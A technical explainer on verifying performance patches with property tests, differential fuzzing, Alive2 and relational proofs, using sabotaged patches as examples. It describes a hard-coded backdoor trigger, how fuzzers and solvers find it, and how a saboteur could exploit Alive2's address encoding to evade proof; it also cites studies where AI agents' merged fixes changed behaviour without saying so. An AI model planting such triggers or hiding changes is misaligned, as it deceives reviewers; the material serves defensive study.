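The symmetry test misses patches D and E, as well as a function that always returns 0, because all three are symmetric on every input. The sensitivity test catches all three if it uses long enough tags and, for patch D, the right processor. Patch B violates both properties, but only when the second tag starts with the fixed value and differs from the first, so these tests are no more likely to find it than a comparison with the reference is. The property tests have an advantage if patch B has already become the reference. Comparing it with a new version that contains the same fixed value would show no difference on any input, but both property tests would fail if they happened to use that value.

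Most properties describe only part of what a function should do. Naziri and colleagues give the example of a sorting function whose output must be in order. A version that drops elements can still satisfy this property, so a second test has to check that the output contains the same elements as the input. Similarly, a compressor and decompressor that both leave their input unchanged pass the round-trip test. For a performance patch, comparing outputs with the reference is usually the stronger test if the reference is trusted and fast enough.

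### Property tests written by AI agents

Finding good properties takes time and knowledge of the code, and AI agents can now do much of this work. In *Agentic Property-Based Testing*, Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues (2025) tested 100 Python packages with an agent running Claude Opus 4.1. The agent read the packages, wrote and ran property-based tests, and reported the failures it judged to be bugs. One test split a dictionary into chunks and checked that the chunks could be put back together. It failed because a function in a library for Amazon's cloud services kept returning the first chunk, and the maintainers merged a fix. The agent produced 984 reports at an average cost of $5.56 each. The researchers reviewed 50 of the better-ranked reports and found that 56% described real bugs.

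Naziri and colleagues ran this agent with a newer model, Claude Opus 5, on ten large programs, including PyTorch, the database PostgreSQL and the compiler Clang. They filed 180 bug reports from its tests. Of these, 44 duplicated reports that other people had filed after the model's training data ended. Maintainers confirmed 65 of the rest as real bugs, rejected 3 and had not yet responded to the others.

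About 41% of the agent's tests compared a result with another run or another implementation, much as a differential fuzzer does. One test checked PostgreSQL's `nth_value`, which returns the value in the n-th row of a range, against a function that lists the whole range. For some ranges with tied rows, `nth_value` returned no value although the list contained one. The test skipped every query that the server rejected, so it could not detect when the server wrongly rejected a valid one.

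Many failures of these tests are false alarms. Naziri and colleagues examined 30 distinct failures and found that only 9 were real. The others came mostly from wrong expectations in the tests. Such failures are simple to sort when checking a performance patch, because the same test can also run on the old code. If both versions fail in the same way, the patch did not cause the problem. If only the new version fails, the test has found a difference between them, even if the property it checks is wrong.

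### What a run without failures establishes

Suppose the patch and the reference differ on a fraction p of the inputs that the generator produces. The probability that n independent tests all miss the difference is

> (1 − p)ⁿ ≈ e^(−pn)

which is 5% when pn is about 3. So if n tests find no difference, p is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. For 1,000 tests, DIFUZZI's default, the bound is 0.3%.

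This bound applies only to inputs drawn in the same way as the tests, so it does not cover inputs chosen by an attacker. Patch B gives the wrong answer on about one random tag in 2⁶⁴, but an attacker who knows the fixed value can send it every time. The bound also assumes that the tests are independent, which is not strictly true of a fuzzer that makes new inputs from old ones.

The fixed value in patch B is a rare-input trigger, a condition that almost never holds in testing and switches on different behaviour. A billion random tests a second for a day make 8.64 × 10¹³ tests. There are 2⁶⁴, or about 1.84 × 10¹⁹, possible values, so the chance of hitting the right one is

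> 8.64 × 10¹³ / 1.84 × 10¹⁹ ≈ 4.7 × 10⁻⁶

or about 5 in a million. At that speed, an even chance of finding the trigger would take about 400 years. If the day's tests find nothing, they bound the failure rate at 3.5 × 10⁻¹⁴. Patch B's rate of about 5.4 × 10⁻²⁰ is far below that, so the bound is correct and gives no protection against the patch.

### Finding a trigger by watching comparisons

A fuzzer can take patch B's fixed value from the patch itself instead of guessing it. *ROSA* (2025), which uses fuzzing to look for backdoors, notes that hard-coded usernames and passwords may rely on comparisons with fixed values.

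*BullsEye* (2026) explains that the fuzzer AFL++ has a technique called CmpLog, which records both sides of each comparison while the program runs. When patch B receives an ordinary tag, CmpLog records the first eight bytes of `b` and the constant `0x7C3A91E5D2086BF4`. The fuzzer looks for those eight bytes in its input, replaces them with the constant, and runs both versions again. Patch B now returns 1 and the reference returns 0. CmpLog can therefore find within a few runs an input that random search would take centuries to find.

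This technique goes back to *REDQUEEN: Fuzzing with Input-to-State Correspondence*, which is based on the observation that parts of the input often appear almost unmodified in the running program. If the generator scrambles the bytes before it builds the tags, the fuzzer may not find the bytes it has to replace.

LibFuzzer also traces comparisons. Its optional value profile setting counts the bits in which the two sides of a comparison differ and treats each new count as new coverage, so the fuzzer keeps inputs that come closer to a match. A random tag differs from patch B's fixed value in about 32 of 64 bits. If the fuzzer always took the closest input so far and flipped one of those 64 bits at random, it would need about 260 tries on average to match the value. A real fuzzer wastes many tries on other changes, but the search is still feasible. According to LLVM, the setting can halve the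 fuzzer's speed and make the corpus several times larger.

Another method is to solve for the input. The tool follows the program's calculations with symbols in place of the input bytes, collects the conditions for reaching a branch, and uses a solver to find values that satisfy them. *Fuzzing-based Mutation Testing of C/C++ Software in Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025) describes hybrid fuzzers, which explore most paths by ordinary fuzzing and use this slower method for narrow conditions when coverage stops growing. An SMT solver can also search for a difference between the two programs without a fuzzer.

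Some conditions can't be satisfied by any of these methods. The program may transform the input so much before the comparison that neither copying nor solving produces a suitable input, or the condition may depend on something outside the input. Even an ordinary checksum can block a fuzzer. LLVM's manual suggests disabling such checks in a special build for fuzzing, but then the tests run on different code from what users receive.

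If no test enters the branch that patch B adds, the fuzzer's coverage report marks its `return 1` as never executed, and a reviewer can ask why a faster comparison needs it. A line coverage report would not flag patch E, because patch E runs the same line for short and long tags.

### Differences found in AI-written code

*A Differential Fuzzing-Based Evaluation of Functional Equivalence in LLM-Generated Code Refactorings* (Dristi and Dwyer, 2026) measured how often language models change what a program does when asked only to speed it up or simplify it. Six models rewrote 364 Python programs from three collections of programming exercises. The prompts told them to return the program unchanged if they could not improve it safely. This gave 4,368 rewrites, and Dristi and Dwyer analysed 3,538 of them after removing those that timed out or did not compile. They ran each single function on 2,000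 generated inputs and each whole program on 1,000.

Depending on the model, between 19% and 35% of the rewrites gave a different result from the original on at least one input. The overall rate was about 26% for both speed-ups and simplifications. The exercises' own tests missed 202 of the 933 faulty rewrites, just over a fifth. The collection with the most tests, about 21 per exercise, missed a slightly larger share than the one with three per exercise, perhaps because many of its tests cover the same code paths.

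*Test-Driven Approaches to Software Engineering with Large Language Models* (2026) warns against reading these percentages too broadly. The 19 to 35% applies only to rewrites that survived the filtering. The 21% (202 cases) is a share of the faulty rewrites, and amounts to about 6% of all the rewrites analysed.

The models in this study are also old. GPT-4o, which had the lowest error rate, came out in 2024, and CodeLlama in 2023. Current models probably make fewer such mistakes on short exercises, so the study is better evidence about the weakness of the tests than about the models.

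Fuzzing also misses differences. In the later evaluation of DIFUZZI, Dristi and Dwyer ran the fuzzer on pairs of programs that the exercises' own tests could tell apart. It found a difference in every pair where the programs differed by a single edit, but in only 92% of the pairs of separately written solutions. A project should therefore add fuzzing to its existing tests, not replace them.

Kachroo, Hui and colleagues (2026), in *Functionally Equivalent or Not?*, used Claude Opus 4.6 to look for differences in 331 bug fixes by AI agents, all of which had passed their tests. The model proposed inputs and predicted what the agent's fix and the developers' fix would do on them, without running either. It flagged 109 fixes, and running the code confirmed a difference in 94 of them, or 28% of the 331. Some of these differences may be legitimate, since two developers can fix the same bug in different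 ways, though a performance patch has much less room for such choices.

*Merged, Not Measured* provides the closest evidence on real performance patches. The study took 30 performance fixes that AI agents had written and maintainers had merged, generated tests for the changed lines, and ran them on the code before and after each fix. The outputs differed for 24 fixes. For ten of these, the difference was intended or did not affect callers. The other 14 changed the code's behaviour, and their descriptions did not mention the change. The study selected fixes that were easy to build and run in isolation, so these counts are not an estimate for performance patches in general.

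Several of these faults look like patch E. A rate limiter, meant to block clients that send too many requests, let a blocked client through once more than 1,024 clients were active. Another program crashed when it reached its 32nd type of component. A faster lookup missed a key that had been inserted in descending order. The tests that came with the fixes ran most of the changed lines (a median of 89%), but not on the inputs that made them fail. A generator that tries sizes just below, at and above powers of two, and data in ascending and descending order, would have a good chance of finding all three faults.

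## Checking all inputs of a function with an SMT solver: Alive2

An SMT solver can find patch B's fixed value without running either version of the function. Alive2 translates both versions into a logical formula that has a solution only if the new version does something the old one does not allow, then passes the formula to the SMT solver Z3. Lopes and colleagues built Alive2 to check LLVM's optimisation passes, but it accepts any two functions in LLVM IR, so a reviewer can compile the old and new versions of a C function to IR and compare those. The reviewer does not have to write test inputs or help with the proof. The result covers only the IR, though a variant called arm-tv extends the check to ARM machine code.

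### Translating instructions into logic

Alive2 goes through a function and writes each result as an expression in the function's inputs. For two instructions from a comparison of numbers x and y, the expressions are:

```
%t = xor i32 %x, %y         t = x XOR y
%c = icmp eq i32 %t, 0      c = if t = 0 then 1 else 0
```

Where two branches join, an if-then-else expression selects the value from the branch taken, so one formula can describe every path through the function. Alive2 encodes integers as bit-vectors and handles floating-point numbers with the solver's built-in rules for IEEE arithmetic.

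### Poison and undef

LLVM treats undefined behaviour in two ways. Division by zero is immediate undefined behaviour, because it makes many processors stop the program. A milder error, such as overflow in a signed addition from C, produces a special value called poison, and the program continues. The compiler can move an addition earlier, for example out of a loop, even if it might overflow there, because a poison value has no effect unless it is used. Arithmetic on poison gives poison, and branching on it is undefined behaviour.

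A second special value, undef, stands for any value of its type and can differ each time the program reads it. It now comes mostly from uninitialised memory. The `freeze` instruction turns poison or undef into an arbitrary value that then stays the same. LLVM adopted it in version 10, according to Lee (2021), *A Validated Semantics for LLVM IR*.

| x | x + x | Branching on whether x is 0 |
|---|---|---|
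| 5 | 10 | Allowed |
| poison | poison | Undefined behaviour |
| undef | Any number, even or odd | Undefined behaviour |
| `freeze` of poison or undef | Any even number | Allowed |

Alive2 represents each value as a pair, an expression for the value and a flag that is true if the value is poison. For a signed addition of x and y, with flags pₓ and p_y, the pair is:

```
value  = x + y
poison = pₓ or p_y or (x + y overflows)
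```

For undef, Alive2 uses a new variable at every read. If x may be undef, x + x becomes

```
(if x is undef then u1 else x) + (if x is undef then u2 else x)
```

and since u1 and u2 can differ, the sum can be odd. In LLVM, some bits of a number can be undef while others are fixed. Lopes and colleagues left this out for function arguments, which are either completely undef or not undef at all, because the full version would have made the formulas far harder to solve. They thought it unlikely that this would hide many bugs.

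### Memory as blocks and offsets

*An SMT Encoding of LLVM's Memory Model for Bounded Translation Validation* (Lee, Kim and colleagues) describes how Alive2 handles memory. Each global variable, stack variable and heap allocation is a separate block with its own size. A pointer consists of a block number and an offset within that block. Reading or writing outside the block, or after the program has freed it, is undefined behaviour.

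Alive2 represents the contents of each block as an array in the solver's logic, with one entry per byte. When patch A reads eight bytes at once, Alive2 reads eight entries and joins them into a 64-bit number. The solver can then relate this number to the individual bytes that the reference reads.

The solver has to check the case where two pointer arguments refer to the same block. In Necula's loop, if the caller supplies the pointer a, the solver can make it point into the block that holds g and so find an input on which the two versions differ.

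Considering every possible overlap would soon make the formula too large. Lee and colleagues therefore separate the blocks that a function allocates from all others, since a pointer argument cannot refer to a block allocated after the call began. In their five test programs, over 96% of the pointers used to read or write memory could refer to blocks in only one of the two groups, and half could refer to only one block.

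For programs that allocate heap memory, Lee and colleagues require a patch to pass two checks, one assuming that `malloc` always succeeds and the other that any call may fail. With only the first, Alive2 would accept a patch that removes the test for a null pointer. With only the second, a program without that test would have undefined behaviour in some execution, so Alive2 would accept any replacement for it.

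### Loops up to a bound

Alive2 replaces each loop with a fixed number of copies of its body. A jump that would start another iteration after the last copy goes to a special block instead, and Alive2 adds the precondition that neither program reaches this block. The check therefore excludes longer executions, so they can't cause false alarms, but Alive2 misses any differences that occur only in them.

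The two versions may need different numbers of copies. A compiler can combine 32 iterations into one by using vector instructions, which process several numbers at once. For such a change, Lopes and colleagues recommend at least 64 copies of the original loop, enough to cover two iterations of the new one. When they increased the number of copies for LLVM's own tests, running time grew linearly, and Alive2 proved fewer tests because more ran out of time or memory.

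### No new function calls

Alive2 does not look inside functions that the code calls. It assumes that an unknown function can return any value and change any memory it has access to, but that two calls with the same inputs have the same effects. Each call in the new version must match a call to the same function in the old version, and its inputs must be the same as the old call's or better defined. Alive2 treats a call without a match as undefined behaviour in the new version, so the check fails unless the old version is also undefined on that input.

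This rule blocks a tag comparison that also sends the tags over a network or writes them to a log, even if only rare inputs trigger the call. But it also blocks harmless changes, such as moving code into a new helper function or calling a faster library routine. Patches B, D and E all call A, for example, so the compiler first has to inline A (copy its code into the function that calls it).

Inlining does not help if the new function's code is unavailable, but Alive2 has built-in descriptions of some library functions. For example, LLVM replaces a `printf` call that prints a constant string with a call to the simpler `puts`, and Alive2 can accept this only because its developers described both functions. In 2021 they had described 117 of the 463 library functions that LLVM recognises, some only partly.

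Patch D calls `cpu_has_avx512`, which the reference never calls. If that call remains in the IR, Alive2 rejects the patch, but it would also reject a patch that uses the same call to choose between two correct routines.

### The refinement formula

A function that reads undef or uses `freeze` can have several outcomes on one input. Let N stand for the choices that determine the outcome of the old function, and N′ for those of the new one. The condition that Lee and colleagues give for a correct change is then:

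```
for all I, I′ and O:
    if   valid(I, I′) and I ⊒ I′
    and  there is an N with pre_old(I, N)
    and  there is an N′ with pre_new(I′, N′) and new(I′, N′) = O
    then there is an N with pre_old(I, N) and old(I, N) ⊒ O
```

I and I′ are the inputs of the old and new function, including memory. The sign ⊒ means "is refined by", so I′ is either the same as I or better defined. This allows for a caller that the compiler has already optimised. O is the outcome of the new function, which includes the return value, the final memory and a flag for undefined behaviour. The condition `valid` covers general facts, for example that two global variables have different addresses. The conditions `pre_old` and `pre_new` contain each function's preconditions, including the limit on loop iterations.

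Every outcome of the new function must be one that the old function allows for some choice of N. Lobo, McIver and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Removing Undef Values from LLVM IR*, show that replacing 2 · y with y + y can break this rule. Suppose y is an undef 8-bit number. The new function reads y twice and can get 1 and then 0, so O = 1. The old function reads y once and always returns an even number, so no choice of N gives 1. The opposite replacement is correct, because y + y can produce any even number by reading the same value twice.

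To check the condition, Alive2 negates it and has Z3 search for a solution. The solver has to find inputs and an outcome O of the new function such that

```
for every N:  not (pre_old(I, N) and old(I, N) ⊒ O)
```

If no solution exists, the change is correct within the loop bound and Alive2's other approximations, provided Z3's answer is right. The solver has to find one input and then rule out every choice of N for it. This combination of "there is" and "for every" makes checks slow, and Lobo and colleagues expect them to become faster once LLVM no longer has undef.

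Instead of sending one large formula to Z3, Alive2 checks these conditions in turn:

1. Some input satisfies the preconditions.
2. The new function has undefined behaviour only where the old one does.
3. Both functions return on the same inputs, except where the old one has undefined behaviour. A function might instead end in a call such as `exit`.
4. The new return value is poison only where the old one is.
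5. The new return value is undef only where the old one is undef or poison.
6. The return values are equal wherever the old one is neither undef nor poison.
7. The new final memory refines the old one.

The separate queries are easier for the solver, and the one that fails gives the user a more precise error message.

### Two optimisation errors in LLVM

When Lopes and colleagues checked the compilation of five applications, most of the errors they found came from a single rewrite:

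```
select i1 %x, i1 %y, i1 false    →    and i1 %x, %y
```

The `select` instruction returns y if x is true and false otherwise. For ordinary values, `and` gives the same result in all four cases. The difference is in the poison flags:

| Instruction | Value | Poison if |
|---|---|---|
| `select` | if x then y else false | pₓ or (x and p_y) |
| `and` | x and y | pₓ or p_y |

The fourth query looks for an input on which only the new result is poison:

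```
(pₓ or p_y)  and not  (pₓ or (x and p_y))
```

If pₓ were true, the second bracket would be true and the whole formula false. So pₓ must be false, and p_y must be true for the first bracket to hold. The second bracket is then false only if x is false. This leaves one counterexample, x = false and y = poison, for which `select` returns false and `and` returns poison.

Such an input can come from C code like `ok && a + b > 0`. If `ok` is false, C never evaluates `a + b`, so an overflow there would not matter. But the compiler may compute the sum early and get poison. With `select` the result is still false, but with `and` it is poison, and a branch on it is undefined behaviour. A processor would compute false AND anything as false, so the rewrite does no damage by itself and tests of the compiled code can miss the error. A later pass may then rely on the undefined behaviour and change the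 program further.

Another error came from a change that resembles a common performance patch. LLVM replaced the sum ((a + b) + c) + d of four signed 8-bit numbers with (a + c) + (b + d), so that the first two additions could run in parallel. With a = c = 100 and b = d = −100, the original computes 0, then 100, and returns 0. The new version computes 100 + 100 = 200, which exceeds the 8-bit maximum of 127, so the result is poison. The developers fixed this by removing the flag on the new additions that turns overflow into poison. The additions then wrap around on overflow and give the right sum.

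### The tag comparison with 16-byte tags

To check the tag patches, a reviewer first sets n to 16 in both functions and inlines the calls to A. The reference needs 16 iterations and one more test to leave the loop, so a bound of 17 is enough.

The reviewer also has to exclude uninitialised tags. On these, the reference returns undef or poison, while patches B and C branch on such a value, which is undefined behaviour. Alive2 would therefore reject both patches, and the counterexample for B might not contain the secret constant. Applying LLVM's `noundef` mark to the bytes that the reference reads excludes these inputs, because they then cause undefined behaviour in the reference too.

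Patch A then passes. The reference ORs together 16 XORs of single bytes, and A ORs together two XORs of 64-bit numbers. Both results are zero exactly when all 128 pairs of bits match. XOR and OR work on each bit separately, so the solver should find the equivalence easy to prove, and the proof covers all 2²⁵⁶ pairs of tags.

Patch C also passes, because the formula doesn't include running time. If C were the reference and A the patch, Alive2 would reject A. C stops at the first difference, so it can return 0 even if only the first byte of each tag is readable. A always reads eight bytes at once, which would be out of bounds in that case.

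Patch B fails. The solver needs an input on which B returns 1 and the reference returns 0. B returns 1 for a wrong tag only if the first eight bytes of `b` equal the constant, and this condition gives the solver all 64 bits directly. It also has to make the tags differ somewhere. One solution, with the bytes in the order in which most processors store them, is:

```
a = 00 00 00 00 00 00 00 00   00 00 00 00 00 00 00 00
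b = F4 6B 08 D2 E5 91 3A 7C   00 00 00 00 00 00 00 00
reference returns 0, patch B returns 1
```

It makes no difference to the solver how rare this value is among random tags.

Other triggers are harder for the solver to find. Suppose a patch multiplies the two halves of `b` as 64-bit numbers and accepts the tag if the 128-bit result equals a fixed number, the product of two large primes chosen by the saboteur. The solver would have to factor that number to find a counterexample, and would very probably time out. The verdict would be "unknown" rather than a false proof of equivalence, but a project that merges patches after a timeout would still accept this one.

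### Patch E and the loop bound

Patch E is correct for 16-byte tags, so it passes that check too. Suppose the reviewer leaves n free to cover tags of every length. The first error is at byte 4,097, which the reference reaches only in its 4,097th iteration. With any loop bound below 4,096, no counterexample satisfies the precondition, and Alive2 prints "Transformation seems to be correct!"

The message is the same for a much smaller bound. Lopes and Regehr describe a version of Alive2 that unrolled each loop only once. With that setting, checking the tag comparison for all n would cover only tags of at most one byte. Fixing n at 16 is safer in this respect, because no execution within that bound would satisfy the precondition, and the first query would detect this.

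To expose patch E, Alive2 has to make more than 4,000 copies of the reference's loop, and it may well run out of time or memory. A reviewer who has noticed the number 4,096 in the patch can change it to 8 in a copy of the patch and check that with a low bound. If nobody has noticed the number, the reviewer needs a proof that covers any number of iterations.

### What the 2021 evaluation found

Lopes and colleagues ran Alive2 on about 36,000 functions from LLVM's own tests. It flagged 121 of the optimisations, including 15 that were due to bugs in Alive2 or to tests designed to fail. The largest group, 43, went wrong only when a value was undef. The researchers reported 47 bugs, and LLVM's developers had fixed 28 of them by publication, seven with patches from the researchers.

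All these tests were passing when Alive2 found the bugs. LLVM's tests usually look for an expected piece of text in the optimised code, such as a shift instruction in place of a division. They don't check whether the new code gives the right result for every input. By 2021, according to Lee, LLVM's developers were using Alive2 daily in code reviews.

Results on whole applications were more modest. For the database SQLite, LLVM's passes changed about 12,200 functions, with a function counted once for each pass or batch of passes that changed it. Each solver call could use up to one minute and 1 GB of memory.

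| Result for SQLite | Pairs of functions |
|---|---|
| Proved correct | 2,314 |
| Refuted | 38 |
| Timed out | 2,102 |
| Ran out of memory | 100 |
| Used an unsupported feature | 7,543 |

Z3 failed to reach an answer on most of the remaining pairs. Alive2 proved 19% of all pairs, or about half of those without unsupported features. More time would not have helped much, since raising the limit from one minute to five increased proofs by less than 5% and refutations by less than 17% across the five applications.

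A performance patch is likely to be harder to check than these pairs, but a reviewer has only a few functions to work through. The reviewer can often set a length to a constant, remove an unsupported feature or give the solver several hours.

To find out how many bugs Alive2 misses, the researchers also tested it on 36 randomly chosen known LLVM bugs. Alive2 detected 29. Five of the seven misses occurred because the tested version assumed that a function call never changes the caller's local variables, even if the caller has passed their addresses to other code. Another bug involved an infinite loop, which Alive2 does not support, and the last appeared only after about 2¹⁶ iterations, much like the error in patch E. After the researchers rewrote the tests by hand to avoid these limits, Alive2 found all but one of the missed bugs. The check for the remaining bug did not finish within an hour.

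### Missed bugs instead of false alarms

Lopes and colleagues aimed for no false alarms, since compiler developers soon stop using a tool that keeps reporting correct code as wrong. When Alive2 encounters an instruction it does not support, it usually assumes that the instruction could return any value and change all memory. If the solver then finds a counterexample, Alive2 checks whether it depends on that assumption and, if so, lists the unsupported feature instead of reporting an error. A proof under the same assumption is still valid, because it holds whatever the instruction does.

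Other approximations leave out behaviour that can occur, so they can let a wrong patch pass. The most important is the loop bound. Lee and colleagues also limit how many bytes the library functions `memcmp`, `bcmp` and `strlen` may examine, and exclude longer inputs from the check. They justify such shortcuts partly by assuming that the compiler is not malicious, and acknowledge that this assumption may not hold everywhere.

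It does not hold for a patch whose author may be a saboteur. In the encoding that Lee and colleagues published, the address of a local variable always has its top bit set to 1, and all other addresses have it set to 0. No ordinary compiler pass would take advantage of this, but a saboteur could add these lines to patch A:

```c
char t;
if ((intptr_t)&t >= 0 && load64(b) == 0x7C3A91E5D2086BF4) return 1;
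```

A signed number with its top bit set is negative, so in this encoding the first condition is never true. The solver would treat the `return 1` as unreachable and accept the patch. But on ordinary 64-bit computers, the addresses that programs use have a top bit of 0, so the first condition is always true and the function behaves exactly like patch B.

Code that compares tags does not need to turn an address into a number, so a reviewer could reject the patch for that alone. Unsupported features and slow arithmetic call for the same caution, because a saboteur can add them to stop Alive2 from reaching a verdict. If a compiler was written in good faith, Alive2 misses a bug only by chance and will probably find others, but a saboteur can read about Alive2's limits and needs to exploit only one. A proof from Alive2 is therefore much stronger evidence against mistakes than against sabotage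 designed to get past it.

### Performance and coverage in 2026

Alive2 is still much better at refuting wrong changes than at proving correct ones. In *LLVM Translation Validation Automated with Large Language Models and Lean*, Liao, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested it on 30 correct and 30 wrong changes to short pieces of integer code without loops, allowing two hours for each change. They chose the changes so that Alive2 could settle only half of each group within ten seconds.

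| | Settled within 10 seconds | Settled later | Not settled in two hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 correct changes | 15 | 5 | 10 |
| 30 wrong changes | 15 | 14 | 1 |

The totals of 20 proofs and 29 refutations depend on this choice of cases, so they are not success rates for typical code. Extra time helped much more with the wrong changes than with the correct ones, and the median refutation took a tenth of a second.

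Large formulas are not the only cause of timeouts. For unsigned whole numbers, dividing x by y, rounding down and multiplying by y again never gives more than x. Alive2 could not prove this for 32-bit numbers in two hours. The solver turns division and multiplication into large circuits of single bits, which obscure the simple algebraic reason. A language model wrote a proof of the same fact for the proof checker Lean in under six minutes. Liao and colleagues also used this method on some loops without a bound. A patch that replaces a division with multiplications and shifts is therefore a poor candidate for Alive2 at full width, but the tag comparison is a good one.

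Alive2 can check floating-point code, but this is often slow. It follows the IEEE rules closely enough to have caught LLVM removing an addition of +0.0, which can change the sign of a zero result. In 2021 it did not support the 80-bit floating-point format of x86 processors.

Fast code often uses vector instructions, and according to *[ANNOUNCE] Alive2 now supports X86 vector intrinsics*, Alive2 now handles the SSE2 and AVX2 vector instructions of x86 processors. It can therefore analyse a tag comparison that uses them to process 16 or 32 bytes at once.

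Alive2's memory checks are changing along with LLVM. When code copies eight bytes that contain a pointer through an integer variable, LLVM's rules do not connect the copy to the memory block that the pointer referred to. Alive2 can therefore reject a patch that speeds up copying by moving memory in larger pieces. Lobo and colleagues propose a byte type that holds raw memory of any kind, and added it to LLVM and Alive2. This removed 330 error reports from compiling the graphics library Draco. It also introduced some false alarms, because Alive2 does not record where in a function a local variable's address becomes known to other code. Lobo (2026), in *[llvm] [IR] Add initial support for the byte type (PR #178666)*, wrote in March that the first part would go into LLVM once the automatic tests had passed.

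The byte type is also meant to make undef unnecessary. Alive2 still found 136 wrong optimisations in LLVM's tests in 2026, and 25 of them would be correct if undef did not exist. Liao and colleagues already describe undef as deprecated and switched it off for function inputs in their experiments. But LLVM's *[llubi] Add support for undef values (#205602)* describes the deprecation as planned and undef as still widely used inside the compiler. Switching off undef inputs when checking a patch makes the solver's work easier, but the result then applies only if callers never pass undef.

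Function pointers and missing descriptions of library functions were the most common obstacles in the 2021 applications, and Alive2 skipped any function containing a function pointer. It also did not support exceptions, volatile and atomic memory accesses, or casts from integers to pointers. These lists are now five years old, so the surest way to find out whether a current version supports a feature is to check a small function that uses it, along with a deliberately broken copy that Alive2 should reject.

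## Proving loops and rewritten algorithms equivalent

Alive2 would have to copy the reference's loop more than 4,000 times to expose patch E. A proof by induction, like the one Necula's validator used for the loop with g·i + 3, needs no copies. Induction proves patch A equivalent to the reference for tags of every length.

### A relational invariant for patch A

A relational invariant is a statement that links the variables of two programs and holds whenever both have reached a chosen pair of matching points. Suppose that n is divisible by eight. One iteration of patch A then handles the same bytes as eight iterations of the reference, so the start of each iteration of A matches the start of every eighth iteration of the reference. Let d be the reference's 8-bit accumulator and D the 64-bit accumulator of patch A. The invariant is:

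```
both programs have the same a, b, n and i
i is divisible by 8, and i <= n
d = 0 exactly when D = 0
```

The proof consists of three checks:

1. At the start, i, d and D are all 0, so the invariant holds.
2. Suppose it holds at some i below n, and let x0 to x7 be the XORs of the next eight byte pairs. The reference ORs all eight into d, one after another. Patch A puts them side by side in a 64-bit number and ORs that into D. The new d is zero exactly when the old d and all eight XORs are zero, and the new D is zero exactly when the old D and all eight XORs are zero. The old d and D were zero together, so the new ones are too. Both programs have also moved i forward by 8.
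3. At the end, n − i is either 0 or at least 8, because both numbers are divisible by eight. Both loops therefore stop at i = n, and patch A's second loop has nothing left to do. The reference returns `d == 0` and patch A returns `D == 0`, which are the same.

If n is not divisible by eight, up to seven bytes remain. Both programs handle these one at a time, and after each iteration d is still zero exactly when D is zero, so the proof covers every n.

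An SMT solver can carry out all three checks. The second involves only eight bytes from each tag and two accumulators, so its formula does not grow with n. The invariant also requires very little detail about either program. A proof about the reference alone would have to establish that d is the OR of all the differences so far, whereas the relational proof only needs to track when d is zero.

### Where the proof fails for patch E

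Patch E runs patch A with n cut to 4,096, so the first two checks succeed as long as i is below 4,096. The third fails, because at i = 4,096 patch E stops and the reference goes on if the tags are longer. One could try to rescue the proof by letting the reference run on while patch E waits. Each further iteration of the reference then has to keep d and D zero together although D no longer changes, and the solver finds a state in which it does not:

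```
i = 4096, n = 4104, d = 0, D = 0, a[4096] = 0, b[4096] = 1
```

The next iteration sets d to 1 and leaves D at 0. The solver can pick this state directly, so nobody has to notice the number 4,096 in the patch or unroll the loop that far.

A check can fail even when the patch is correct, because an invariant may allow states that no execution reaches. For instance, without the condition that i is divisible by 8, the solver could pick i = 12 and n = 16, and the third check would fail on that state even though patch A's first loop never reaches it. The verdict is then "unknown" until someone finds a better invariant. For patch E, running both programs on two 4,104-byte tags that differ only at that byte confirms the fault.

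Letting one program wait does work for patch C. When C returns 0 at the first difference, d in the reference has just become nonzero. OR never turns a 1 back into a 0, so d stays nonzero and the reference also returns 0. A proof that lets one program wait must also show that the other finishes. *Relational Hoare Logic for Realistically Modelled Machine Code* (Mazzucato, Mohamed and colleagues, 2025) uses almost the same pair of programs as its running example.

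### Relational Hoare logic and product programs

Relational Hoare logic, which Nick Benton described in 2004, provides rules for building these proofs out of smaller ones. Its basic statement has the form

> C ~ D : Φ ⇒ Φ′

where C and D are fragments of the two programs. If the condition Φ links their states beforehand, Φ′ links them afterwards. In an example from Wang and colleagues, C adds 1 to x, D adds 2 to y, and both conditions are that y is twice x. The statement is true because y + 2 = 2(x + 1). One rule joins statements about consecutive fragments if the result of the first implies the condition of the second. The rule for loops asks for an invariant that the two loop bodies preserve.

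Finding that invariant is usually the hard part. The two Mandelbrot programs reset x and y at different moments, so the invariant at the top of the outer loop needs three cases. Before the first pixel, x and y are zero in both programs. Between pixels, they are certain to be zero only in the original. After the last pixel, they have the same values in both.

A product program merges the two programs into one, so that an ordinary verifier for single programs can do the work. For the reference and patch A, with n divisible by eight, it could look like this:

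```c
uint8_t d = 0;  uint64_t D = 0;
for (size_t i = 0; i < n; i += 8) {
    for (size_t j = i; j < i + 8; j++) d |= a[j] ^ b[j];   // reference
    D |= load64(a + i) ^ load64(b + i);                    // patch A
    assert((d == 0) == (D == 0));
}
```

If the assertion can never fail, the programs return the same result. A product that ran the whole reference and then the whole patch would be just as valid, but the verifier would have to work out the full effect of each loop before comparing them. The difficulty of the proof therefore depends on how the product pairs up the steps.

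Both methods can handle any optimisation whose steps can be paired with steps of the old code, including vector instructions, unrolled loops and values carried from one iteration to the next, but someone has to find the pairing and the invariant. Mazzucato and colleagues apply relational Hoare logic directly to ARM and x86 machine code, and say they gave up automation to get a sound and complete logic.

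### Guessing the matching points from test runs

Optimised cryptographic code can run to thousands of instructions, far too many for a person to pair up by hand. Lim and Nagarakatte (2019), in *Automatic Equivalence Checking for Assembly Implementations of Cryptography Libraries*, let test runs suggest the pairs. Their tool, CASM-Verify, works as follows:

1. It unrolls all loops and turns each program into a graph, in which every node is an intermediate value calculated from earlier ones.
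2. It runs both graphs on random inputs and groups the nodes that had the same value every time.
3. Beginning with the nodes nearest the inputs, it asks the solver Z3 whether each guessed pair is equal for all inputs, and merges the pair if so.
4. It reports that the programs are equivalent if their outputs have merged.

In one example, the reference calculates (a ≫ 13) XOR (a ≫ 9), where ≫ rotates the bits of a number to the right. The assembly code saves an instruction by calculating ((a ≫ 4) XOR a) ≫ 9. After Z3 has proved these equal, the tool represents the result as a single unknown in later queries and leaves out how either program calculated it. If a query fails in this form, the tool tries again with the full calculation.

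Lim and Nagarakatte checked eight assembly routines from OpenSSL for SHA-256, ChaCha20 and AES-128 against references they had written from the published standards. They also compared two pairs of assembly versions with each other. The solver returned no answer within 12 hours in any of the ten cases when given the whole question as one formula. CASM-Verify proved all ten, taking between 4 minutes and 3 hours 41 minutes, and Z3 confirmed more than 99.9% of the guessed pairs. One comparison failed at first because the researchers had misread the ChaCha20 standard and written a reference with twice as many rounds as the standard specifies.

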